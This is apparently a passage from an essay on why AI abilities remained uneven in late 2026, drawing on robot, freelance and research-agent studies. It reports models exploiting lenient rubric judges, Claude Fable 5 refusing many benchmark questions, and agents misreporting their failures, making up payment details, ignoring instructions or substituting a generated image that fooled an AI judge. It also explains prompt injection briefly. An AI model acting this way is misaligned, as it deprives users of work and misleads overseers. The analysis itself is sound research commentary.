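One way to create feedback for hard-to-check tasks is to write down what a good answer should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. A second model judged which criteria an answer met. In the simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, an answer that meets the first and third gets a reward of 1.3/2.0, or 0.65.

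In the version that worked best, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall score. This improved results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to 31% compared with a judge that had no criteria. In a smaller comparison, models scored 32.0% when a language model wrote the criteria without reference answers, 35.9% when it had them, and 34.8% when people wrote the criteria. The method therefore still relies partly on experts or stronger models to supply good answers.

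A model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and evaluation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with the same judge but checked its decisions against a panel of three much stronger models. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the judge's new credits early in training and 65% later. A typical mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

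With a stronger judge, the share of rejected credits in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%. But the criteria also left things out, which better judging didn't fix. The strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the criteria, but preferred the model from before training when they judged the answers without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and wordier.

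One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), hides a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same list twice. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* also treats it as a warning sign when a judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's fall. A judge that is too generous would give high scores throughout, so generosity alone can't explain the split. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study in which using automatic checks for some questions and written criteria for others worked better than using either alone. Feedback on open-ended work is improving, but it is still easier to exploit than a check of the answer to a sum.

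### The 15-puzzle experiment

A model can also fail because its training data leave out examples that people would find trivial. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) demonstrated this with the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He wrote each puzzle as a sentence, with 16 symbols for the starting board, then one for each move and a full stop. He trained a small language model from scratch on a million such sentences, generated by a puzzle-solving program.

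The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 boards, it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It showed no sign of uncertainty, giving its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

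The model failed because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million boards would probably include none. Two boards are exactly one move away, and the chance that the million starting boards included either is about one in five million.

Those two boards had appeared during training, since every complete solution passes through one of them just before the end. But they always came after a long list of moves, never as the starting board. The model had learned to finish a long solution from these positions, but not that a solution could also start from them.

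Adding more data of the same kind would be a very inefficient remedy, because Bhatia would need about five trillion random boards to expect a single example that starts one move from the end. A person who knew about the gap could add some easy boards instead. The experiment clearly shows how a model can excel at hard cases and fail at easy ones. It is weaker evidence about large commercial models, which have much more varied training and also learn by reinforcement.

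Large models have had trouble with sliding puzzles too. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four language models the three-by-three version without software tools. Even when a program supplied the valid moves, none of the models solved a puzzle. The essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* reports similar failures in models from early 2025. Its author is certain that training on these puzzles would fix the failures, but doubts that a system needing such training can reason about anything new. Those models are now old, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against that doubt.

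### Skills with few examples

It is harder to generate examples of a skill that people seldom write down. Toner describes a colleague who manages research grants at her university. The job involves several awkward computer systems and instructions that are sometimes out of date, and the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception. Little of this is available as text, whereas a developer can give a model all of a program's source code.

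Training on physical work also takes time and equipment. If each of the 1.6 million attempts in Cheng and colleagues' training took a robot one day, 1,000 robots would need nearly four and a half years. According to Erdil's evolutionary account, people start with an advantage in physical work, which makes the shortage of examples more serious.

Training on long tasks provides little feedback for the effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens (fragments of text) on each question from a maths contest, and a later version used about 23,000. A verdict of right or wrong contains at most one bit of information, so the first version got no more than one bit for about every 12,000 tokens. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to predict. A business plan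 that takes three years to succeed or fail provides only one verdict in that time, and luck may have decided it.

### Partial learning in a small network

A model may also learn only the parts of a skill that its training rewards. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a game to study this in very small networks. On each board, four records add weights to five slots, but only the total in slot 1 matters. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low one switches it off, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict the next board, and the mode determines the odds for that board.

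After training, a simple statistical tool could read the total for slot 1 from the network's internal state 97% to 98% of the time, but the totals for the other slots only 5% to 10% of the time. The network had mostly learned what it needed for its predictions, so it would be poorly prepared for a new task that depended on slot 2.

The network's average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences its probabilities were off by 25 percentage points, as much as if it had the mode backwards. Its mistakes were concentrated near the boundaries between low, middle and high totals.

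The format of the information also mattered. The networks misread between zero and two of the 24,435 possible boards when Tsiokos supplied exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, but between 10 and 317 when he supplied the same totals as ordinary numbers.

The game is so simple that Tsiokos could measure exactly what the networks had learned, which is rarely possible with a commercial model. But these networks had only a few dozen internal units and played a single artificial game, and he leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. His results show that this kind of uneven learning can happen, but they don't show that it explains why a chatbot misreads a clock.

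### Fixed weights

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can use a correction during a conversation because the correction is in its context window, the text it can take in at once. In the next conversation, the correction is gone unless software has saved it as a note. Fixed weights are the main reason current models lack continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience, and they help explain why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

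Longer context windows help somewhat. If an office worker reads, hears and writes 50,000 words a day, or roughly 65,000 tokens, a million-token window would be full after about three weeks of work. Notes take up less space, but a person or a system has to choose what to record, and practical skill is hard to write down.

The obvious solution is to keep training the model on its own work, but new training can damage old skills. Imitating maths solutions, for example, made Qwen worse at following instructions. In a tiny-scale experiment by Tsiokos, a network that had calculated every total exactly got some wrong after a single training update aimed at better predictions. Reinforcement learning seems to cause less damage than imitation, but Cheng and colleagues found that it can also make models worse at some tasks. Reliable continual learning therefore probably needs a new method and a way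 to tell which experiences are worth learning from.

### What models lose from pictures and words

Before a language model can use a picture, an image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. Fine details can disappear at this stage, and the language model can't recover them, however well it reasons. Text has a similar problem, because a model receives fragments of words rather than letters. To count the letters in a word, it must have learned how each fragment is spelled.

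Toner mentions models from 2024 that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. A higher-resolution image makes this kind of error less likely but requires more computation, because doubling the width and height gives the encoder four times as many patches of the same size.

Lost detail can't fully explain the gap, because tools for manipulating the pictures didn't close it on the everyday visual questions. The screenwriter John August saw something similar when he asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to put together a photographed jigsaw puzzle. Codex attributed the failure to the poor photograph, so he laid out the pieces on a clean, labelled background. It then traced their outlines much better but still failed to fit them together. Better input wasn't enough in this case, though one anecdote can't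 show where the difficulty lies.

Some visual tasks suit training with automatic checks because they have clear answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers have used this training for reading text in images, counting objects and locating them. It's harder to check automatically whether a model has understood why someone stopped running after a bus.

### How small errors add up

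A system that rarely makes mistakes can still be unreliable on a long task. If it gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, it completes all of them with probability *pⁿ*. Over 100 steps, it succeeds 37% of the time if *p* is 99%, and 90% of the time if *p* is 99.9%. The number of steps it can complete half the time rises from 69 to 693, so making a tenth as many errors allows tasks ten times as long.

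This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. If errors cluster, a system can complete many more tasks with the same accuracy per step. Suppose it gets half the steps wrong in 2% of its tasks and none wrong in the rest. It still gets 99% of all steps right, but it completes 98% of its tasks instead of 37%.

Self-correction also changes the result. If the system notices and repairs a fraction *c* of its errors, its success rate becomes

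(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, repairing half its errors raises its chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine tenths raises it to 90%. But some errors can't be undone, such as paying the wrong person or cutting a part too short. This is one reason Narayanan distinguishes tasks by how much harm errors do. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he pointed out that research agents, which only write reports, were more useful than agents that shop online.

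Cotra asked whether a slow, expensive agent that checked everything three times would be reliable enough. If three independent attempts at each step are each right 99% of the time, a majority vote is right 99.97% of the time, and the chance of getting 100 steps right rises to 97%. But voting doesn't help when every attempt repeats the same mistake. Bhatia's model chose its first wrong moves with more than 97% probability, so a vote among three attempts would choose the same wrong move at least 99.7% of the time. Narayanan said an agent like the one Cotra described would convince him, but he had seen no sign that more computation alone could solve reliability. METR's time horizons have grown greatly since then, so compounding errors have evidently not been a fixed limit, though we can't tell from the longer horizons how much of the improvement came from computation.

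### What developers choose to train

Developers can fix many weaknesses, but they have to choose which ones to work on. Karpathy, in a text that hsu.cy (2025) reposted, writes that models' abilities "spike" around the tasks they practise with automatic checks. This practice doesn't always need much data or computing. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 problems were enough for most of the gains in maths and coding, and a run with 5,000 took about three hours on one machine with eight graphics chips. Training a leading model takes far more, but in both cases someone first has to notice a weakness, consider it important and write suitable problems.

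Shu and Wei (2026) try to turn this competition for attention into a mathematical theory in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. Each training update changes a model's abilities by different amounts, and they call each ability's share of the total change its "optimisation energy" share. The shares add up to one, so a larger share for coding leaves less for planning unless improving one also improves the other. They define jaggedness as the variance in improvement across abilities and claim to prove that uneven shares lead to uneven improvement.

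The proof does not work as written. Suppose coding receives three units of training and planning receives one, but the planning unit comes later in training and is three times as effective. The two abilities then improve equally, even though the theory's assumptions are satisfied. The definition of jaggedness also doesn't account for where each ability started, so a model that improved only at its weakest skill would count as jagged although its skills had become more equal.

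The paper makes testable predictions, such as that uneven updates early in training lead to uneven abilities later. But it presents no experiments, so for now it describes the problem without providing evidence about its cause. Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that developers' choices matter. They changed the mixture of problems, and the model's coding improved.

### What more computing power can fix

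These causes call for different remedies, and more computation is a complete answer to few of them.

| Cause | What more computation offers | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost detail in pictures | Sharper images | Better understanding of what the details imply |
| Occasional slips in long tasks | Repeated attempts and checks | Caution where mistakes can't be undone |
| Missing examples that a program can generate | Little, if the new data have the same gap | Someone who notices the gap |
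| Weak feedback on open-ended work | Stronger judges | Criteria that cover everything important |
| Lessons lost after release | Longer context windows | A way to learn without damaging old skills |
| Unrecorded, physical or very long tasks | More practice in simulations | Time and experience in the real world |

Cotra and Narayanan disagree mainly about the last row. Narayanan thinks that systems must learn many unusual cases inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast they can improve, because companies have to wait for failures to happen and customers may not want to be test subjects. Cotra suggests that a system trained on games, code and other simulated tasks could become so good at learning that it needs very little real experience. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer of this kind would count against his view.

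The experiments on maths training are an early, indirect test of this question, with mixed results. In some models, skills carried over from maths to coding and planning, but in others the same training worsened performance on unrelated tasks. All of these tests took place on a computer, with answers that a program or a language model could score within minutes, so they don't show how well practice in simulations would prepare a system for work in a university's grants office or a chemistry laboratory.

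## Which tasks do people still do better in late 2026?

People still do better than AI at most manual work, at jobs they have to learn as they go, and at long projects where nobody has written down every requirement. They are also better at judging which ideas are worth pursuing and at dealing with others who try to mislead them. An AI system may do worse at these tasks because it lacks a skill, uses it unreliably, or needs too much time or money, or because its developer stops it from doing something it could do.

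A restriction of that kind can look like a lack of skill in test results. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an August 2026 article, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused many questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. It scored 93.18% when testers let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions, but 55.56% when they counted refusals as failures. Human experts average 81.2%, so whether Fable 5 outscores them depends on how testers treat refusals. Anthropic could close that gap by changing a policy, but most of the other gaps require better systems.

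### Physical work

On 17 September 2026, the Californian company Figure published results for its humanoid robot, running the company's Helix 2.5 model, in 30 homes the robot had never entered. The robot had three chores: collecting scattered objects in a basket, folding towels and putting them away, and making beds. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* adds that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore.

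The robot had practised these chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. A version without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded just 9% of the time. These are the company's own results, and Gulf News reported in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* that no independent reviewers had checked them. Figure didn't publish a human score, but most adults would finish chores like these almost every time.

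A household that gave this robot three chores a day would see at least one failure on about four days out of five. At a success rate of 99%, it would see about one failure a month. To reach 99%, Figure has to cut the failure rate from 44% to 1%, which means halving it five or six times.

Other developers let general-purpose language models control robots. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test of this on 25 November 2026 (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). Nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks, while separate software kept it balanced. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5, and the older GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1.

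All nine models got full marks for walking a robot around a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they put only five dishes in the rack. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven models broke a dish at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

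GPT-6 Astra showed a similar split on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that it did very well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models were more precise but had trouble with the knowledge tasks. Astra briefly led the ranking, though a few more precision tasks might have put another model first.

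Robots are also slow and expensive to run. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average AI processing cost of $164.34 per attempt. Robocurve then changed the control software so that Astra could adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for another AI response. With these changes, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes and a cost of $12.72 per attempt. If a person needs ten seconds for this job, the improved robot still takes 24 times as long, and its processing costs as much as paying that person about $4,600 an hour.

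A cost that falls by 92% without a new model is unlikely to be a lasting barrier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) also found that, on five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. If the pace since September continues, Playground expects that within a year the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, for about $12 each.

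That forecast extends a trend of only three months, in which two new language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, produced much of the gain. Playground also reports that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved. Its main index compares systems with an older robot model, π0, which the leader now beats with odds of about 104 to 1. The odds measure how much robots have improved, but a system could beat a weak predecessor almost every time and still be much worse than a person.

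Workplaces are easier than homes for robots because a company can arrange the job around them. In a ten-month pilot in 2025, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds. According to Market Business News, BMW added safety barriers and partitions. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) offered companies a service for adapting its robot models to their applications, but they must supply data from each one. A new warehouse worker needs some training too, but can usually start from a few instructions.

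Companies are starting to sell home robots that can't yet manage a home alone. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a cleaning service. Buyers of NEO, a $20,000 home robot from 1X, can schedule a human expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates more independent work. GPT Astra directed a humanoid in a kitchen it had not seen before, where the robot sorted cartons and coffee bags and fetched medicine that was initially out of view. The demonstration covered only two jobs in one kitchen, so it doesn't show how often the method would work elsewhere.

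In physical work, robots therefore still lag behind people in skill at gripping and precise movement, in reliability at most other tasks, and in cost. Given the progress since August, any particular robot benchmark could be solved soon. Dependable work in ordinary homes will probably take longer because each home can contain something the developers didn't expect. A Fauna Robotics robot, for example, walked well on almost every surface but tripped on one unusually rough carpet.

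### Learning on the job

People usually get better at a new job over their first months, but current AI models don't improve this way, because their weights normally stay fixed after release.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, asked experts what prevents AI from automating most cognitive work. Some thought this would be impossible without continual learning, according to AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*. AISI names two existing benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, that test how well models use context. Learning a job involves using information from earlier conversations, but a model could do that well without getting any better at the job.

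A more direct test would let a system practise and then measure its performance on new examples. The Artificial Analysis robot test comes close. Each model had five practice runs per task, in which it could develop strategies and save instructions for itself, before it was tested in rooms with different layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra then got perfect scores on the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor. Even after practice, no laundry ended up in the washing machine. Without scores for models that hadn't practised, we can't tell how much the saved instructions helped.

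Written notes won't give a robot a steady grip, but a lesson is easier to keep when it can be built into software. In Robocurve's experiment, the improvement came from new control tools that OpenAI's Codex helped develop. Later attempts could benefit from these tools even though Astra's weights hadn't changed. A company could build up such tools much as it builds up written procedures.

Some tasks require experience that never becomes a written procedure. Toner's husband, for example, is a chemist who builds parts, finds out why they don't quite work and rebuilds them. A senior colleague with decades of experience could have advised him over a video call. Toner doubts that an AI system without that hands-on experience would do well in the colleague's place, even though giving such advice is officially a remote "cognitive" task.

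Developers can also reduce how much a system needs to learn on the job. Figure says that Helix 2.5 used half as much adaptation data as its predecessor and succeeded as often in 30 unfamiliar homes as the predecessor had at a single site. If pretraining covers enough kinds of home, a robot needs to learn less about each new one.

AI systems trail people at continual learning mainly because they lack the skill, rather than because of cost or permission. This will probably remain a weakness as long as released models keep fixed weights. It is hard to predict when that will change, because a single new method could be enough. AISI suggests watching whether techniques that let models adjust their own weights, such as Self-Adapting Language Models, move from laboratory demonstrations into practical use.

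### Long, untidy projects

In field tests, researchers put AI in charge of a real project and record what goes wrong. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, a fridge with a payment terminal on top. It chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers. According to Toner, Claude didn't accept an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up. After employees asked for tungsten cubes, it began selling metal objects at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. It also told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and red tie. AISI notes that the shop didn't make a profit.

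Another project, AI Village, gives several models computers and a shared goal. In one round they competed to sell merchandise, and Google's Gemini sold some. It then wrote a blog post that attributed its difficulties to software bugs, but most of these were its own misclicks.

Both examples come from 2025, and agents have since become much better at operating computers, so Gemini's clicking problems are poor evidence about late 2026. The shop's problems may last longer because they involved ordinary business sense. Normal Tech's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, which surveys ten field tests, explains why such trials are useful alongside benchmarks. Many benchmarks test whether an agent can write code, for example, but publishing even a simple phone app involves many other steps.

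In November 2026, before the public launch of Claude Fable 5.2, Ethan Mollick asked the model to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He writes in One Useful Thing that the model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and designed the marketing and prices.

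Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students, though Fable put its chance of success at 20% to 40%. He stopped the project before launch, partly because he worried it would take customers' money without giving them something good in return. The trial therefore shows that Fable can plan a plausible business, but it didn't test whether a model could run one, as Project Vend did.

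The Remote Labor Index is a broader measurement, based on 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

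| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at the benchmark's launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* presents the last three results, which were on the leaderboard by July 2026. Fable 5's score equals 38 of the 240 projects. The number of projects alone makes that score uncertain by about 4.6 percentage points either way, and the score is too old to show what Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

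The human level on this benchmark is somewhere between 50% and 100%. If a second freelancer repeated all the projects, evaluators would sometimes prefer the first one's work, so the second would score below 100%. Two equally good freelancers would each win half the comparisons if there were no ties, but a tie counts as a success, which raises the score above 50%. Fable 5 scores far below 50%.

In one of the Center for AI Safety's examples of the remaining failures, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models did, but the prongs that held the stone looked careless on close inspection. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of the projects that agents failed when the benchmark was new, and incomplete work in 35.7%. Cutting a video off halfway or leaving out a file is a reliability problem, while amateurish drawing shows a lack of skill.

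The length of a project is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take people hours, but they still can't transcribe music or test a game in real time. A client therefore can't use the time horizons that METR measures for software to decide which freelance projects to give to an agent.

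Cost is still an obstacle in some cases. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent the full budget every time, each successful project would cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. The actual cost is lower because many projects end before reaching the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to check the work.

The gap may close quickly. The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, an increase of about sevenfold in the odds of success. Another increase of that size in the odds would bring the rate to 58%. Part of the gain came from better conditions, though. The original agents could spend only $30 per project, and the newer ones had a second agent criticise their work before they submitted it.

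*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives a reason not to rely on one ranking. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, but on the freelance projects, Fable 5's success rate was two and a half times GPT-5.5's. The freelance benchmark also leaves out work that requires talking to the client, so agents could do well on it and still have trouble with that part of freelancing.

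### Judgement and taste

Research requires deciding which questions and methods are worth the effort, and nobody can check these decisions automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this with the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. The papers' authors graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

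Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for the language model and separate funds for graphics chips. It could delegate work to other agents, run experiments and ask AI reviewers for criticism.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing environments. People patched a bug in the software that ran the agents and asked for a more readable final draft, but the agents did the research themselves. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They praised the literature reviews and considered the first hypotheses similar to their own, but the agents dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five.

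The agents also made poor use of criticism. In about fifteen rounds of revision, their own review process never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent, so they could have afforded to try another. They also ignored explicit instructions about exploration time and paper length.

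The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but they listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents. Reviews of two bad papers aren't enough to tell whether these reviewers are reliable, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

The comparison with people is also less direct than the headline suggests. The original authors spent months on their questions, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Leading AI conferences reject most human submissions too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An agent with a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper would fail twice in a row 49% of the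 time.

The low scores and the detailed logs are stronger evidence than the two rejections alone. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a forecasting question beforehand had wrongly expected the agent to get stuck in technical errors it couldn't fix, so they had underestimated its engineering ability.

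Fable 5.2 may be much better at research than Opus 4.8. Mollick asked Fable to find an open question in entrepreneurship and write a paper about it. It found that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Several later measures of business activity didn't change to match, which suggests many of the extra companies did little business.

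Mollick considers the design clever and, on a first reading, better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had similarly responded to criticism by adding caveats. Mollick had also asked Fable to register its plans publicly in advance, but it did not, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. No person had fully checked its findings.

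Mollick saw lapses of taste in another project, a website that recreated a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick complained. He isn't always sure whether such lapses come from a weakness in the AI or from his own vague instructions.

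These are one user's impressions, without a comparison group or independent graders. Mollick is also selling a book that presents taste as a human advantage, as he explains in a September post in One Useful Thing. The post describes projects he guided with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. For one of them, a film trailer, he rejected the first joke and asked for a more cinematic version but made no production decisions. This evidence suggests that a person with good judgement can get expert work from AI with very little effort, and may still be needed to say when a draft is dull or a study is too long.

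AI systems still fall short here mainly in evaluating their own work. This gap looks less permanent than it did in the summer, since Fable's weaknesses were closer to those of a talented student than to those of the rejected papers. Trained AI reviewers might narrow it further. It will probably last longest where people disagree about what is good, because developers have no agreed standard to train on.

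### Work against an opponent

Some jobs involve people who want the worker to fail. Toner contrasts scientists, who can use AI without anyone trying to mislead it, with companies that serve the public and armed forces that face an enemy. In a common attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or message that an AI agent will read. Toner said in October 2025 that models were becoming harder to manipulate, but people could still do it with enough time and effort.

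An average success rate is misleading in jobs where an opponent can keep looking for a weakness. If a manipulation works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A trick that works on one copy of a model will often work on the other copies too, whereas a con artist who fools one bank clerk still has to fool the next.

A mild version of the problem appeared in the freelance benchmark. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match people's verdicts on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, not from its crude 3D model. An evaluator had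 to open the model in the right software to catch this. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.5 intended to deceive the client, but a judge that misses such a substitution would be easy to exploit deliberately.

These numbers favour people because the human verdicts were the standard. People also fall for scams, and a fair comparison would try the same tricks on employees and AI agents. Until agents do well in such tests, organisations have good reason not to let them approve payments or handle secrets alone. This gap in reliability will probably last longer than a fixed skill gap, because attackers adapt to each new defence.

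### How AISI's list has aged

Most of the experts AISI interviewed believed that larger language models would be enough to automate most cognitive work, so AISI's list may omit obstacles that sceptics consider fundamental. It also leaves out physical work. AISI's summary describes six limits in detail, and newer results have weakened the case for some of them much more than for others.

| Limit | Evidence AISI gave or suggested | By late 2026 |
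|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | Wins in contests with human judges, such as essay prizes | Weaker, but Fable 5.2 still needed an outside critic |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Length of software tasks doubled every seven months | Much weaker in software |
| Complex environments | Claude's unprofitable shop | Somewhat weaker, with 15.8% of freelance projects automated |
| Reliability | Tests of long reasoning and invented facts | Weaker for facts, still serious for robots |
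| Adaptability | Memory tests and models that change their own weights | Little changed |
| Original insight | Papers in leading journals | Weaker in maths, uncertain elsewhere |

AISI expected models to complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2030 if the length of tasks they could manage kept doubling every seven months. By May 2026, METR had estimated that length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 more doublings. Models would reach that length in spring 2028 even if each doubling took seven months, and in mid-2027 if each took four.

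Mollick found no major errors, and neither did checks by several other AI models, in the website about Auden's course, which drew on 35 major works and Auden's published criticism. This was a single project, but a reader would once have checked such a site for invented facts first.

Original insight is harder to assess. Most of the experts considered its absence a major shortcoming, and AISI noted that AI-written papers tended to recycle ideas or pursue dull ones. In his September post, Mollick mentions that an AI had apparently solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, though amid controversy. If the solution holds up, it is strong evidence against the view that AI systems are generally unable to produce new ideas. Mathematics is unusual, though, because a proof can show that a new idea works, whereas the agents studying personas and data tables had to decide for themselves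 whether their ideas were worth another week of work.

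## Will the gaps shrink as AI improves?

People who ask whether AI's gaps will shrink may mean one of three things. They may be asking whether a system's best and worst skills will move closer together, relative to people's. They may care only whether its worst skills will rise above human level. Or they may want to know how many years will pass between the first task on which AI matches people and the last.

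The lags between tasks can shrink while a system's abilities stay just as uneven. In the parity-time model, faster progress shortened the lags and the system eventually beat people at all three tasks, but its profile never became smoother.

The same thing can happen with time horizons. Suppose a model's horizon is 64 times longer for programming than for operating a computer through its screen, a difference of six doublings. If both horizons double every seven months, computer use reaches a one-day horizon three and a half years after programming does. If both double every four months, the lag is two years. The programming horizon remains 64 times longer in both cases.

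In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) thinks the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while every model still makes basic mistakes at something. On this view, by the time AI matches people at its worst skill, its average performance will be far above theirs. Waiting for AI to stop making silly mistakes therefore means reacting late, even if it may feel cautious. Coey offers no measurements, though, and anyone can lower the worst score by adding a harder task to the list.

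### The debate over persistence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the gaps to close more or less together. In 2024 he pictured "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could do everything a human remote worker does. Toner considers one of his charts the clearest example of this expectation. It shows a line rising with computing power, past GPT-2 (labelled a preschooler), GPT-3 (an elementary schooler) and GPT-4 (a smart high schooler), to an automated AI researcher.

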